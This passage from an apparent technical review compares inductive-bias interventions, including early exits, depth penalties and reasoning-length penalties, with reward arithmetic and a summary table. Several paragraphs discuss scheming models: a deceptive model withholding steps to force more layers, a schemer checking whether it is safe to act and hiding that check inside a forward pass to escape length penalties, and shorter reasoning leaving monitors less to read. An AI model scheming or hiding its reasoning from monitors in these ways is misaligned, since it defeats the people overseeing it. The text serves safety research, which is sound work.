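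Early exits attach an output layer to each hidden layer, or to some of them, and reward the network for answering sooner. If the network stops at layer l with probability pₗ and its loss there is Lₗ, one suitable objective is

Σₗ pₗ(Lₗ + βl),

where β is the price of a layer. Suppose the loss is 0.30 at layer 10 and 0.25 at layer 20. The ten extra layers lower the loss by 0.05 and cost 10β, so the network should stop at layer 10 if β is above 0.005. The right price is hard to choose, since a high one makes the network answer before it has done the necessary work.

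An early exit saves computation only if the network stops running at that point. It also limits depth but not width, so it doesn't penalise parallel reasoning. Colognese adds that an already deceptive model could withhold a key step in the early layers so that more layers run.

A depth penalty could instead depend on how much computation each layer does, measured for instance by the size of its update to the residual stream. But size is a poor measure of computation. A layer can write a small signal that a later layer amplifies, so the penalty might shrink the updates without shortening the computation. Colognese suggests that better interpretability tools might one day measure computation well enough to penalise it directly.

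For models that reason in writing, the simplest target is the length of the text. A basic length penalty gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts a small amount for each token. At 0.00005 per token, a model that is right 90% of the time using 4,000 tokens gets an average reward of 0.70, and one that is right 84% of the time using 2,000 tokens gets 0.74. Training would therefore favour the less accurate model. This penalty changes the objective, so it isn't an inductive bias in the strict sense.

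In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette tested such a penalty by reducing the reward for a correct answer when its reasoning was long compared with the model's other answers to the same question. Two open-weight reasoning models then needed considerably less compute to run and kept most of their accuracy. In *L1* (2025), Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck trained a model to reason for a length stated in the prompt, which let users trade accuracy against compute.

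Results like these show that models can use less compute, but they aren't evidence about a model's motives. The argument that a speed bias discourages scheming works only if the scheming uses tokens that training can remove. If a schemer spent 50 tokens per answer on checking whether it was safe to act, dropping them would raise its reward by only 0.0025 at the penalty per token given above, and random differences in reward between answers could easily hide a gain that small. The schemer could also do the checking within a forward pass, where a length penalty doesn't apply. Shorter text also gives people who monitor the model less of its reasoning to read.

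To separate the two claims, researchers could train several copies of a model to pursue a hidden aim in rare situations, then continue training half of them with a length penalty and half without, keeping accuracy equal. If the hidden behaviour faded faster under the penalty, that would support the claim about motives. If the text got shorter but the hidden behaviour faded no faster, the penalty would only have reduced the computation needed to generate text.

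### Choosing an intervention

For a signal with few input variables and little noise, Fourier features are the natural first choice because they need no change to the network or the optimiser. Derivative losses suit problems where exact derivatives are available. With noisy data, it is usually safer to leave the bias unchanged or to strengthen it with lower input frequencies or smoother activations.

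| Intervention | Bias changed | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier input features | Weaker frequency bias | Kernel theory; image and scene fitting | Fits noise; ripples between data points |
| Sine activations | Weaker frequency bias | Fits images and their derivatives | Unstable with the wrong initial scale |
| Loss on derivatives | More weight on high frequencies | Kernel theory; tests with one input | Amplifies noise; can reverse the order |
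| Gated ReLU features | Weaker frequency bias | Proofs and tests with one input | May not extend to many inputs |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | Weaker frequency bias | Mixed comparisons with plain networks | Unstable and slower training |
| Learned activations | Simplicity bias fitted to the task | More than 20 data sets, small networks | Needs validation data that match later use |
| Early exits, depth penalties | Adds a speed bias on depth | Theoretical argument about motives | Premature answers; parallel reasoning escapes |
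| Penalties on reasoning length | Adds a speed bias on written steps | Lower cost, most accuracy kept | Less reasoning for people to monitor |
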